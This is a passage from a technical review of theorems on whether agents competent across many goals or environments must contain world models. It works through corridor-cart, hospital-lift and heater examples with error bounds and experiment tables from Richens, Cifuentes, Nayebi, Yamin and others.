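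The result also holds when actions make a difference. We can start from a world where they make none and move every probability one hundredth of the way towards its value in the real corridor. If all three actions originally led from room 3 to room 4 with probability 0.5, driving right would then lead there with probability 0.502, and each of the other two with probability 0.495. Every difference between two actions is a hundredth of its real size but has the same sign, so the same actions are best for every target as in the real corridor, and strictly best wherever they are strictly best there. An observer could therefore know the complete ranking of the actions for every one-step goal and still have almost no idea of any single probability.

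In an environment with 20 states, there are more than a million sets of target states. A perfect myopic agent can handle all of them from any starting state without its policy determining any transition probability, but ten diagnostic goals confine the 0.7 transition probability to a range about 0.1 wide. A very large set of goals can fail to require a model for much the same reason that the thousand extra tickets required no new memory in Wentworth's setting. Nayebi connects the myopic case with the constant policies that trivialise the good regulator theorem.

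One-step goals are weak because they only compare one action with another, whereas the diagnostic goals compare p with a fixed threshold. With a single try, the cart has to bet on success or failure before it drives right, and its bet reveals whether p is above or below one half. This test takes only three sub-goals. More tries let the observer raise or lower the threshold.

The depth of a set of goals, like their number, does not by itself show whether achieving them requires a world model. For example, some goals have the form "eventually visit this room, then eventually visit that one", for sequences of any length. A cart that chose its actions at random would achieve all of these with probability 1, because it would eventually reach each room. Even a goal with a thousand such sub-goals therefore requires no knowledge of the corridor. The theorem assumes competence at all goals up to depth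 n, and this assumption works because those goals include some whose best first action depends on how likely a transition is.

### Recovering models from agents that sometimes fail

To test the recovery procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Agents explored it by moving at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents trained for each length. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from this exploration and used the estimates to plan. The recovery procedure had no access to the estimates and used only the agents' choices.

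The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities for three amounts of training.

| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 100 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals made the recovered models more accurate up to a point, after which only better agents did, probably because the agents' own knowledge was the limit. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically leaves an error of about 0.03. The recovered models were therefore about as accurate as we would expect the agents' own estimates to be.

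Every agent failed completely on some goals, with δ = 1, at every depth tested. The theorem gives no guarantee for such agents, but the procedure still worked. The average error fell roughly as one over the square root of goal depth, as the bound does, as long as the agents' average failure rate was fairly low.

With deep goals, a small error in an agent's beliefs can cause total or near-total failure. Suppose p is 0.5 and the goal is to either succeed 100 times in a row or fail 105 times in a row. Both are extremely unlikely, but the run of successes is 32 times more likely. An agent that believes p is 0.48 will choose the run of failures, which gives it a failure rate of 0.97 although its belief is off by only 0.02. The experiment used goals of this type, which offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures.

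The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can extract a model from a policy when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. But Richens and colleagues built a model into every agent they tested, so the results aren't evidence that competent agents have to learn models. Testing that claim would require agents trained without a built-in model.

### Competence in only part of the environment

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *World Models in Pieces* that the problem of deep goals affects every suboptimal deterministic agent that chooses actions using only the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, there is some deep enough goal on which such an agent fails more often than that. It can therefore satisfy Richens and colleagues' condition only up to some limited depth, if at all.

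Their alternative is to ask for competence only on goals whose best achievable success depends on one chosen transition. If the agent's failure rate on those goals is at most δ, with δ below 0.5, an observer can estimate that transition with an error of at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ)

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.037 at n = 101, half the older bound. But its second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper. If n means the same in both formulas, as Lu and colleagues take it to, the older bound is tighter at n = 1,001, with a value of 0.024 against 0.032.

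They then tried this in a maze with 625 cells. They placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. The test compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability, so it can only check whether an agent knows a transition when a simulator or good data already provides that probability.

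Similarly, *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves that an agent that can carry out language instructions across tasks must have a partial world model, which covers the states and actions relevant to what users want. In tabletop robotics tasks, search with partial models was more efficient and earned higher rewards than search with full ones.

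### Agents that act at random

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption, provided δ is below 1/2.

The condition excludes an agent that picks its opening action by tossing a fair coin, whatever the value of k. Exactly one of the two alternatives will come true, so this agent succeeds half the time. Even the best possible agent can do no better than succeed every time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate never exceeds 1/2. Its choices don't depend on p, so they reveal nothing about it. An agent with a lower failure rate has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the gap is wide enough. For δ = 0.1, it must choose that alternative more than half the time once its chance of coming true exceeds about 0.56. In the cart's case, the better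 opening has a chance of 0.65 when k is 6 and 0.62 when k is 7, so the cart's usual choice still changes at 7. The observer has to know how often the cart makes each choice, because seeing it choose once is no longer enough.

Writing m for the number of tries and L for the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ), Cifuentes bounds the error by

√(2p(1 − p)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m

The error still falls in proportion to 1/√m, but the constants are worse. With p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and fifty tries, the error is at most 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent. As δ approaches 1/2, L grows without limit. Cifuentes finds the weaker guarantee reasonable because a randomising agent can mix strategies instead of learning exactly which one is best. Nayebi proves a version for random policies that requires good performance only on average.

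### Agents that cannot see where they are

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to partially observable environments, where the agent receives only some indication of the current state. The same bound holds even if fog makes all five rooms look the same to the cart, as long as the goals still refer to the actual rooms.

The proof works because the diagnostic goals need no navigation. A cart that moves at random in the fog will eventually drive right from room 3 ten times. Each try succeeds with probability 0.7, whether or not the cart can tell it is making one. Only the opening choice matters, so an optimal cart has to know which alternative is likelier. It may achieve the goal without ever detecting that it has. Its knowledge of the wet floor presumably came from a designer or from training in clear air, since it could not have learned this in the fog.

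Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive and explains how much it depends on the choice of goals. If the goals referred to what the cart observes, every policy in the fog would produce the same observations, so an optimal policy would reveal nothing about the corridor. Deadlines or a penalty for slowness might also invalidate the proof, because moving at random would no longer be optimal. The extension therefore gives little reason to think that an agent with poor senses must model what it can't see, unless somebody judges it by facts it can't observe.

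Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, look instead for a model of the observations. (A POMDP is a partially observable environment of this sort.) They prove that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of how its observations unfold, assuming that somebody can repeatedly return the environment to its starting condition. Resets let an observer test the agent many times in the same situation, by starting over until the same history recurs. Without them, the observer has no obvious way to recreate a situation, since two moments that look alike may have different hidden states.

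Waiting for a history to repeat exactly can take a very long time. If a history has ten observations and each has an even chance of recurring, the full history repeats about once in a thousand restarts, and each further observation doubles the wait. Goyal and Yadav show that it is enough to reach a situation that justifies nearly the same beliefs about the hidden state. This adds a small, bounded error but requires exponentially fewer samples.

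### A much smaller set of goals

The diagnostic goals can be described briefly in English, but they become long when written out as alternatives. "At most 6 successes in ten tries" covers 848 orders of success and failure, and "more than 6" covers the other 176. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives, a run of successes and a run of failures, are enough.

In the wet-floor example, an optimal cart that can aim for either three successes in a row or a single failure chooses the successes, because their probability is 0.7³, or 0.343, and the probability of a failure is 0.3. If it would need four successes in a row, it chooses the failure, because 0.7⁴ is 0.24. These two choices confine p to between 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than the original goals give with ten tries.

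For an optimal deterministic agent, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the longest run the observer needs to compare, using goals of depth at most 2n + 1. Cifuentes proves the same rate for deterministic agents with any fixed δ below 1/2, using goals of depth at most 6n + 1, and suspects that the limit on δ only simplifies the proof. The agent's imperfection adds little error because each extra success in a run multiplies the run's probability by p. When p is 0.7, a tolerance of 10 percent shifts the comparison by less than a third of one success.

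This rate is faster than the 1/√n in Richens and colleagues' general bound. For perfect agents, their original goals already give an error proportional to 1/n, so the gain in that case is that the goals are simpler. The number of possible goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially in n, whereas the number with at most two alternatives grows only exponentially, and the proof needs far fewer than that. But the agent must be competent at the right runs for every transition the observer wants to recover, including transitions that no ordinary task would depend on.

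## One goal across many environments

In the theorems about goals, the corridor stays the same while the cart's instructions change. A hospital could instead give the cart one fixed goal and keep changing the building. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well on a single goal across a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

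### Causal models and shifts

A causal model consists of a graph and a set of probabilities. The graph has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second. The probabilities give the chance of each value of a variable, given the values of the variables with arrows pointing to it. Like a purely statistical model, a causal model describes how often different values occur together, but it also predicts what will happen if somebody intervenes to set a variable's value.

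Suppose the lamp beside the hospital lift now shows only red or green, and long records give these frequencies.

| Lamp | Lift works | Lift is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Red | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The lamp may belong to a switch that powers the lift, so that the lift works 90 percent of the time when the lamp is green and 30 percent when it is red. Or the lamp may be an indicator that responds to the lift, which works 60 percent of the time whatever anyone does to the lamp. Both arrangements can produce the same frequencies, so more records of the same kind won't show whether the lamp affects the lift or the lift affects the lamp. But if an electrician jams the lamp on red, the lift will work 30 percent of the time in the first case and 60 percent in the second.

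Jamming the lamp is an example of a shift. Richens and Everitt consider shifts that change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing the lamp at red or swapping its colours. They call these local interventions, and chose them because defining them doesn't require knowing the graph. They also allow mixtures, in which one of several shifts occurs at random.

### How decisions reveal causes

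The cart's one goal is to get medicine upstairs, and its one decision is whether to take the lift or the ramp. The lift scores 1 if it works and -1 if it is broken, while the ramp always scores 0. The cart should take the lift whenever the chance that it works is above 0.5. The cart can't see the lamp, but it receives a notice describing any shift, and it has to decide without practising first.

An observer who knows these scores tells the cart that the lamp has jammed on red. An optimal cart takes the ramp if the lamp is a switch and the lift if it is an indicator, so in this case the observer can tell the causal direction from a single choice.

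To find the probabilities, the observer uses mixtures. Suppose the lamp is a switch. With probability q, the electrician jams it on red, and otherwise he forces the lift to work. If p is the unknown chance that the lift works when the lamp is on red, its overall chance of working is

pq + (1 − q)

When q is 0, an optimal cart takes the lift. As q rises, the cart switches to the ramp when this expression equals 0.5, at q = 0.714. The observer can then solve for p and gets 0.3. A similar test with the lamp jammed on green, mixed this time with a broken lift, gives 0.9. Because the two values differ, the lamp must influence the lift.

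In larger environments, the proof starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works backwards along the arrows. It recovers the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt note that this is surprising because the observer sees only one decision, made for one utility function.

The theorem also covers agents with some regret, measured here as a loss of expected utility. If the cart's regret never exceeds 0.05, it must choose correctly whenever the lift's chance of working is below 0.475 or above 0.525. It then switches its choice somewhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, which puts the observer's estimate of p between 0.26 and 0.33. For small regrets, the possible error grows in proportion to the regret. The recovered graph may leave out weak influences, because an imperfect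 agent can ignore them.

### The assumptions

The breadth premise here is that the agent copes with every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To judge their risks without retraining, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Real doctors presumably cope with only some such changes. Richens and Everitt expect competence under a smaller set of shifts to still require some causal knowledge, though less than the full model.

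The theorem assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes the task easier, so an agent that wasn't told would need at least the same knowledge. But if the agent retrains in each new environment, the theorem implies only that someone could work out the causal model from all of its training data combined, including data from the new environments. The agent need not have had the model before retraining.

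The best decision must also depend on the environment's probabilities. If the ramp were always at least as good as the lift, the cart could take it through every shift, and its choices would reveal nothing about those probabilities, much like the constant controller in the good regulator theorem. The result holds for "almost all" environments, excluding finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable affects how much delivery times vary but not their average. An environment whose probabilities were drawn at random from a smooth distribution would have zero chance of being an exception. But people who design games and machines often build in exact symmetries, so exceptions may be less rare in practice.

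The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision affects its utility only directly, not by changing other variables that affect utility. The cart's choice of the ramp meets this assumption because it doesn't affect whether the lift works. But driving along the corridor changes which room the cart is in, and most control problems involve changes like this, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove the assumption. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan did so in 2025 for sequences of decisions.

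The original theorem's causal model therefore describes how parts of the environment affect one another. The utility function, which the observer must know in advance, contains the consequences of the agent's own actions. As in Wentworth's theorem, the conclusion is substantial but isn't about the transition function.

### Why new environments require more knowledge than new goals

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out the best decision for any other utility function that depends on the same variables. A cart that copes with every shift while pursuing one goal therefore has the information it would need for other goals too.

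Richens and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on goals that the reverse doesn't hold. They consider a state with two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y within one time step. An agent needs only the transition function to plan for any goal, and almost any transition function is compatible with either X causing Y or Y causing X.

If the lamp and the lift change together at each step with the probabilities in the table of lamp and lift frequencies, a cart can use the table to plan optimally for goals of any depth, whether the lamp is a switch or an indicator. When the electrician jams the lamp on red, the table is out of date, and the cart can't tell from it whether the lift will now work 30 percent or 60 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

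Their example depends on X and Y changing in the same time step. If the lamp's colour at one step affected the lift only at the next, the transition function would record that influence. If the cart had an action that set the lamp, the transition function would already contain the result of the electrician's experiment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that transition functions contain some causal information and leave open exactly how much. Their comparison also combines a theorem about long sequences of actions with one that excludes such sequences, so the general claim needs the later extension to sequential decisions. The example still shows that an agent can be perfect at every goal in one environment and unprepared for a small change to it.

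### The internal model principle

In 1976 the control engineers Francis and Wonham proved a theorem about one goal in many environments, the internal model principle. It covers linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add together, and applies to controllers that must cancel a persistent disturbance completely.

Suppose a heater has to keep a hospital ward at 20 degrees when it is 10 degrees outside, and each unit of power warms the ward by one degree. The table gives the ward's final temperature under three controllers as designed, after a fault that weakens the heater, and in colder weather with the heater working properly.

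| Controller | As designed | Each unit gives 0.9 degrees | 5 degrees outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 units | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| 9 units per degree of shortfall | 19 | 18.9 | 18.5 |
| Integral | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The second controller produces heat only when the ward is below 20 degrees, so it can never quite bring the ward to 20. If it supplied 99 units of heat per degree of shortfall instead of 9, the ward would settle at 19.9.

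An integral controller stores a power setting, raising it in proportion to the shortfall when the ward is too cold and lowering it when the ward is too warm. The setting stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the ward settles at all, it settles at exactly 20 degrees. The final setting is 10 units as designed, 11.1 units after the fault and 15 units in colder weather.

While the outside temperature w is constant, it obeys dw/dt = 0. The controller's setting u obeys du/dt = k × shortfall, where k is how quickly it adjusts. Once the shortfall is zero, this becomes du/dt = 0, the same equation that w obeys. In this sense the controller reproduces the dynamics of the disturbance. If the outside temperature rose and fell in a daily wave, an integral controller would always lag a little. To cancel the wave completely, it would need an internal oscillator with a 24-hour period. The error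 could set the height and timing of the oscillation, but the period would have to be built in.

This is a model of the source of the disturbance, not of the whole system. The outside temperature and the heater's condition can't be inferred from the setting of 11.1 units, since a sound heater would end up at the same setting if it were 8.9 degrees outside. Purdue University's *The Internal Model Principle* (2018), a handout for engineering students, quotes a version in which any good regulator must model "the dynamic structure of the environment". Readers could easily take "environment" to include the ward and the heater. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) also cautions that the theorem may not provide the kind of model its name suggests.

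The principle assumes two kinds of breadth. First, the controller must handle a range of disturbances. In *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe the disturbance as an unknown member of a fixed family, which contains all the solutions of one differential equation from different starting values. For the heater, this family is every constant outside temperature. Second, the controller must keep working after small changes to the system it controls, such as the fault in the heater.

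Some condition of this sort is necessary. Sontag points out in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* that a system whose output is zero whatever the disturbance needs no model of the disturbance. A perfectly insulated ward would be such a system. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, makes the role of breadth explicit by assuming "rich" perturbations, which can move the disturbance and the controlled system through all their possible states while the controller's own state stays fixed. If regulation is to remain perfect throughout, the controller's next state can depend only on its current one. The controller must therefore track the disturbance without any error to guide it, which it can do only if it contains a copy of the disturbance's dynamics.

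Sontag proves a version that requires the output to react to sudden changes in the disturbance, rather than requiring the controlled system to vary. His example is a published model of how the bacterium *E. coli* adjusts to a constant level of a chemical in its surroundings. In the model, the total concentration of the cell's receptors changes at a rate equal to the gap between their normal and current activity, so the receptors act as an integral controller. A theorem of this kind can therefore apply to a bacterium with one narrow job, although the internal model it needs is only a quantity that stays constant while receptor activity is normal.

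The principle also depends on perfect regulation. The strong version of the second heater controller kept the ward within a tenth of a degree of its target without an integrator, which would satisfy most hospitals. *A Bayesian Interpretation* observes that a controller that only has to keep a noisy system within some margin must keep reacting to the noise, so it doesn't meet the assumption that it runs on its own while regulation succeeds. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) also reports that a complete extension from linear to general nonlinear systems was still an open problem in 2020.

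### When nobody names the environment

The cart that chose between the lift and the ramp was notified of every shift, but Yamin and colleagues study agents that must infer from experience which environment they are in. Suppose the cart's controls are reversed in some corridors, so the command to drive left moves it right. To turn left at a junction, the cart needs a different command in each kind of corridor, even though the junction looks the same in both.

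Yamin and colleagues prove that a near-optimal agent's memory must distinguish two environments when they require different actions at a shared state. More precisely, the good actions in one environment must all be bad in the other. Every near-optimal policy must also reach the shared state, with probability at least ρ, no later than step T. The agent's memory must then differ statistically between the two environments if its total shortfall in each is less than

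(1/2) × ργ^T × gap

The gap is the value the agent loses by taking a bad action at that state, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies rewards once for each step of delay. With ρ = 0.8, γ = 0.95, T = 10 and a gap of 1, the threshold is about 0.24.

If the agent's memory were the same in both environments, it would choose its actions with the same probabilities in each. No action is good in both, so in at least one environment it would choose badly at least half the time. It would reach the junction at least 80 percent of the time, and discounting would leave at least 0.6 of the full loss, so its expected loss in that environment would be at least 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 of the full loss.

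The result becomes stronger as the agent improves. If both environments are equally likely and the agent's shortfall is at most 0.1, the two distributions over memory states must differ enough for an observer who sees only the memory to identify the environment at least 79 percent of the time. But if the junction comes at step 100, the threshold falls to about 0.002, and an agent can forget the difference between the environments with almost no loss in performance.

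A controller can tell two environments apart without having a model of either. For the cart with reversed controls, one bit is enough, and it could mean "swap left and right". That bit doesn't encode how far the cart moves or how often its wheels slip. The theorem also doesn't require the memory to distinguish environments that never call for different actions.

A second theorem in the paper shows that the missing predictions can be recovered under a stronger assumption. It adds goals that depend on what happens at the next step. For example, a goal might give a reward of 1 if the next move takes the cart to room 4 and 0 otherwise, so the value of driving right equals the probability of reaching room 4. If the agent's memory is enough to estimate such values for every action and a rich enough set of these goals, then some decoder can approximately recover the local transition probabilities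 from the memory. When the goals exactly match the predictions of interest and the value estimates are accurate to within 0.02, the decoder's error is at most 0.04.

A perfect myopic agent can also handle one-step goals, but its policy doesn't determine any transition probabilities. A policy only has to identify the best action, whereas the second theorem requires numerical values for all actions. Competence alone doesn't guarantee that an agent has these values. They are themselves predictions about the next state, so the theorem's assumption is already close to its conclusion.

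### A fork with reversed controls

Yamin and colleagues tested both theorems in ForkWorld, a simulated corridor that leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other down. The agent sees its position and which end it should reach, but not whether the up and down controls are normal or reversed. An agent that always commits to one arm without knowing this succeeds half the time. The researchers trained each type of agent eight times, for 5,000 episodes each.

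They then trained a probe, a simple predictor that reads a fact from an agent's internal activations, to identify the environment. They also trained a decoder to predict the next position from the agent's memory and action. The table gives the success rates, the probe's accuracy on return visits to the fork, and the decoder's error there. The last column gives the error of always guessing the most common next position.

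| Agent | Success | Probe accuracy | Decoder error | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Stores a window of three steps | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The agent without memory did worse than an agent that committed to an arm at random, because it often dithered at the fork. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals. When they told a memoryless agent which environment it was in, it succeeded every time. A recurrent agent, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, had a success rate of only 0.78 with the same information, so difficulties in training probably explain much of the recurrent agents' shortfall.

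On the first visit to the fork, the probe was right only 48 percent of the time for all four agents, because nothing in the corridor reveals whether the controls are reversed. The experiment therefore only loosely fits the first theorem, which measures an agent's shortfall against the best policy for a known environment. No agent could come within the threshold on the first visit, and an agent that knew the environment would have no reason to make a second. The later visits still support the idea behind the theorem, since agents that had tried an arm retained what they learned about the controls.

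The evidence for a decodable world model is weaker. The most successful agent with memory had the highest decoder error of the three, so better performance did not coincide with more accurate predictions. With only two possible environments, the decoder could learn the effects of the controls in each from its own training data. It would then need only one bit from the agent's memory to identify the environment.

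## How much a single goal requires a controller to know

The theorems about many goals and many environments don't apply to a cart whose only job is to reach the pharmacy, but such a cart still needs to know something about its world. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) show in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that if a policy is optimal for even one goal, anyone who learns the policy gains a definite amount of information about the environment. The amount is small compared with what a world model contains.

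### Two rooms and two buttons

Suppose a cart moves between a ward and a pharmacy and has two buttons, A and B. From each room, each button has some probability of putting the cart in the pharmacy at the next step, so four numbers describe this world completely. An engineer doesn't know these numbers and starts with a uniform prior, meaning she considers every combination of them equally likely.

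The cart earns a reward whenever it is in the pharmacy. With only two rooms, its best policy is to press whichever button is more likely to put it there next. It has four possible policies: A in both rooms, B in both rooms, and the two mixtures. If the engineer learns that A in both rooms is optimal, she can rule out every world in which B works better in either room, which leaves a quarter of the worlds she started with. Each halving of the possibilities is one bit, so she has gained two bits.

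In a world with n states and m actions, a policy that picks one action for each state can take mⁿ forms. Harwood and colleagues prove that each of these policies is best in an equal share of the possible worlds. Learning which one is optimal therefore yields

log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits

The shares are equal because swapping the effects of the two buttons in the ward turns any world where pressing A in both rooms is best into one where pressing B in the ward and A in the pharmacy is best. The cart moves exactly as it did under the old policy in the old world. A second swap restores the original world, so the worlds that favour one policy match those that favour the other one to one. Exchanging two numbers doesn't change the volume of a set, so the two sets of worlds have the same volume. The same argument works for any two policies in a world of any size, as long as the reward depends only on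 which states the controller visits.

Under the uniform prior, two policies tie with probability zero, so the overlap between their shares is negligible. The difference between their total rewards is a smooth function of the transition probabilities, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because there is always a world where one policy earns more. In one such world, the first policy's action in a state where the two policies act differently leads straight to the best state, and every other action leads to a random state.

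The result holds for any reward that differs between at least two states. The controller may maximise its long-run average reward, a discounted sum, or the total over a fixed number of steps (with a minor condition if there is only one step).

Richens and colleagues tested their recovery procedure in a world with 20 states and 5 actions, for which the formula gives 46.4 bits. Such a world has about 95 trillion policies, and to someone who knows nothing about it, each is equally likely to be the optimal one. Whoever designed or trained an optimal controller had to find that one policy, and a blind guess would have had a 1 in 95 trillion chance of being right.

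Even a thermostat's optimal policy contains some information about its environment. If the thermostat distinguishes three temperature bands and can switch the heater on or off, the policy carries three bits, one for the better setting in each band. The thermostat's competence depends on these bits, which would be wrong if an electrician reversed the wires.

### Why 46 bits are not a world model

The 20-state world has 100 combinations of state and action. Each has 20 possible next states, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so 19 of those probabilities are free to vary, for a total of 1,900. Recording the probabilities for one action in one state to the nearest hundredth takes about 72 bits, because there are about 2⁷² ways to divide 100 percentage points among 20 states. An optimal policy for one goal therefore carries less information than one row of the 100-row table that a world model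 would have to approximate.

The engineer also learns little from the cart's policy beyond which button is better. Before she learns the policy, her best estimate of each button's chance of leading to the pharmacy is 0.5. When she learns that A is better from the ward, her estimates become 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, but the standard deviation of her uncertainty about each only falls from 0.29 to 0.24. The true values could still be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01. If there were a third button, she wouldn't learn how the two inferior buttons compare, which she might need to know if the cart's goal changed.

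Harwood and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about the form of an internal world model. They do describe n log m as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimality requires, but that is too strong a term for a list of best actions.

The formula contains no term for the reward, so a reward that has a different value in each of the 20 states over a thousand steps yields 46 bits, as does a reward for being in state 7 at either of the next two steps. The argument from breadth would fail if a sufficiently difficult single goal forced a controller to have a rich model. In this setting, difficulty alone can't do that, because a policy can't contain more information than it takes to distinguish it from all other policies.

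A controller must know more in a larger world. With a million states and four actions, an optimal policy carries two million bits, but the transition function has about four trillion free probabilities, so the policy covers a much smaller share of it. Having more actions to choose from also increases what the controller must know, as it did when the dispatcher demanded a number between 0 and 1. The setting leaves out controllers with memory and worlds with hidden states, and a difficult goal might require more knowledge in those cases.

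The 46-bit figure also depends on what the observer already knows. If the engineer in the two-room world thought the cart equally likely to be seeking the ward or the pharmacy, she would learn one bit from its policy instead of two. She would learn whether the same button is better for reaching the pharmacy from both rooms, but not which button is better in either room.

How much an engineer learns from an optimal policy also depends on her prior over worlds. Harwood and colleagues show that she can learn at most n log m under any prior, and exactly that much under every prior that treats the actions in each state as interchangeable. In the five-room corridor with three actions, that is 7.9 bits. But an engineer who knows everything about the corridor except whether the left and right controls are reversed throughout learns at most one bit from the cart's policy, and an engineer with complete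 blueprints learns nothing. The cart is the same in all three cases, so the figure can't be a count of the facts it stores.

Finally, the policy has to be optimal. Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal policies to future work, but the two-room world gives some idea of how much less they reveal. If the engineer knows only that the button the cart presses in each room is at most 0.1 less likely than the other to lead to the pharmacy, she gains 1.5 bits instead of 2. If it can be up to 0.5 less likely, she gains less than 0.4 bits.

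### Competence as a series of bets

Nayebi deals with imperfect agents by treating competence as a series of bets. In each bet the agent chooses between two opposite predictions, such as "the lift will work" and "the lift won't work", and succeeds if its prediction comes true. The margin of a bet is the distance between the probability of the event and one half. If the agent picks the less likely prediction with probability w, its regret, as a share of the best achievable success rate, is

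w × 4 × margin / (1 + 2 × margin)

If the lift works 75 percent of the time, the margin is 0.25. An agent that always bets against the lift succeeds 25 percent of the time instead of the 75 percent it could have achieved by always betting on it, which is a regret of two thirds. An agent with low regret must therefore get most of the lopsided bets right, but it can get bets that are close to even wrong.

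Richens and colleagues assume a limit on an agent's failure rate on its worst goal, but every agent in their experiment exceeded that limit because it failed completely on at least one goal. Nayebi assumes a limit only on average regret over a specified distribution of bets. If average regret is 0.05 and half the bets have a margin of at least 0.25, the agent can choose wrongly on at most 15 percent of that half.

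However, an agent can achieve a low average regret without knowing anything about which action leads where. Nayebi's theorem for fully observed worlds averages regret over bets on whether a transition will happen at most k times in a series of tries, for every transition and every k. In a world with 20 states, the average transition has a probability of only 0.05, so an agent that always bets on "at most k" has an average regret of about 0.05 or less. Its low regret would be no evidence of a world model. Nayebi's theorems about hidden states guard against this by requiring that each of the two answers is clearly right in a reasonable share of cases. Otherwise, a constant answer could succeed, much as a constant controller satisfied the good regulator theorem.

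The same reasoning gives a bound on memory. Consider two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, because an event has a probability of at least 0.5 + γ after one history and at most 0.5 − γ after the other. Let q be the share of cases in which the agent faces such a bet and its memory is the same for both histories. Its average regret is then at least

q × c(γ) / 2, where c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

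Suppose the lift works 75 percent of the time after a green lamp and 25 percent after a red one, so γ is 0.25 and c(γ) is two thirds. A cart that no longer stores the colour must bet the same way, or with the same probabilities, after both. Averaged over the two colours, it bets wrongly half the time and has a regret of one third. If this happens in 30 percent of cases, the cart's overall regret is at least 0.1, however well it does in the rest. A cart with an overall regret of 0.01 can therefore have lost the colour in at most 3 percent of cases.

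The bound doesn't apply to beliefs on the same side of one half, such as those the red and amber lamps justified in the earlier ticket example.

### Changing the odds

As with the guess about the lift, correct even-odds bets can fail to reveal the underlying probabilities. Nayebi proves this with a world of four states, which we can picture as a lift that either works all day or is broken all day. Before the cart reaches the lift, the lift works with probability r, which is more than one half. Whatever the cart does, it will find the lift working at every step or broken at every step. It should therefore bet on any event that includes the outcome where the lift works all day, and against any other event. This rule is optimal whether r is 0.51 or 0.99, so we can't tell the two apart from any set of even-odds bets.

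In the corridor, an observer could get around this by asking about several tries at the same transition, since each number of successes gives a different threshold. Here the lift stays in the same condition all day, so the cart gets only one draw. Nayebi instead varies the odds, as with the tickets, by letting the cart choose between a prize it wins if the lift works and the same prize with a known probability.

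For K evenly spaced thresholds and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten thresholds, the bound on the root-mean-square error is 0.05 at zero regret and 0.15 at a regret of 0.01. Using a hundred thresholds lowers the second figure only to 0.14, because adding thresholds doesn't reduce the 2δ term.

Nayebi concludes that "necessity is task-relative", since agents need only the distinctions that their tasks test. As a corollary, if two agents have almost no regret on the same bets, and neither remembers more than it needs for the confident bets, their memories must be the same except for their labels. Agents that faced different bets could have quite different memories.

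### Models of part of the world

An agent might face many tasks that all concern the same part of its environment. Khetarpal and colleagues derive a world model for that part only. They use "intent" to mean the result an action is supposed to produce, such as having a block in a robot's gripper. A state affords an action if taking the action there is likely enough to achieve its intent. For example, a robot can pick up a block beside its hand but not one across the room.

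Their theorem shows that if an agent is competent at sequences of up to n steps built from afforded actions, its policy must encode approximate transition probabilities for those actions in the states that afford them. The agent can be wrong about everything else. The theorem still assumes competence at many tasks, but those tasks need to cover only part of the world.

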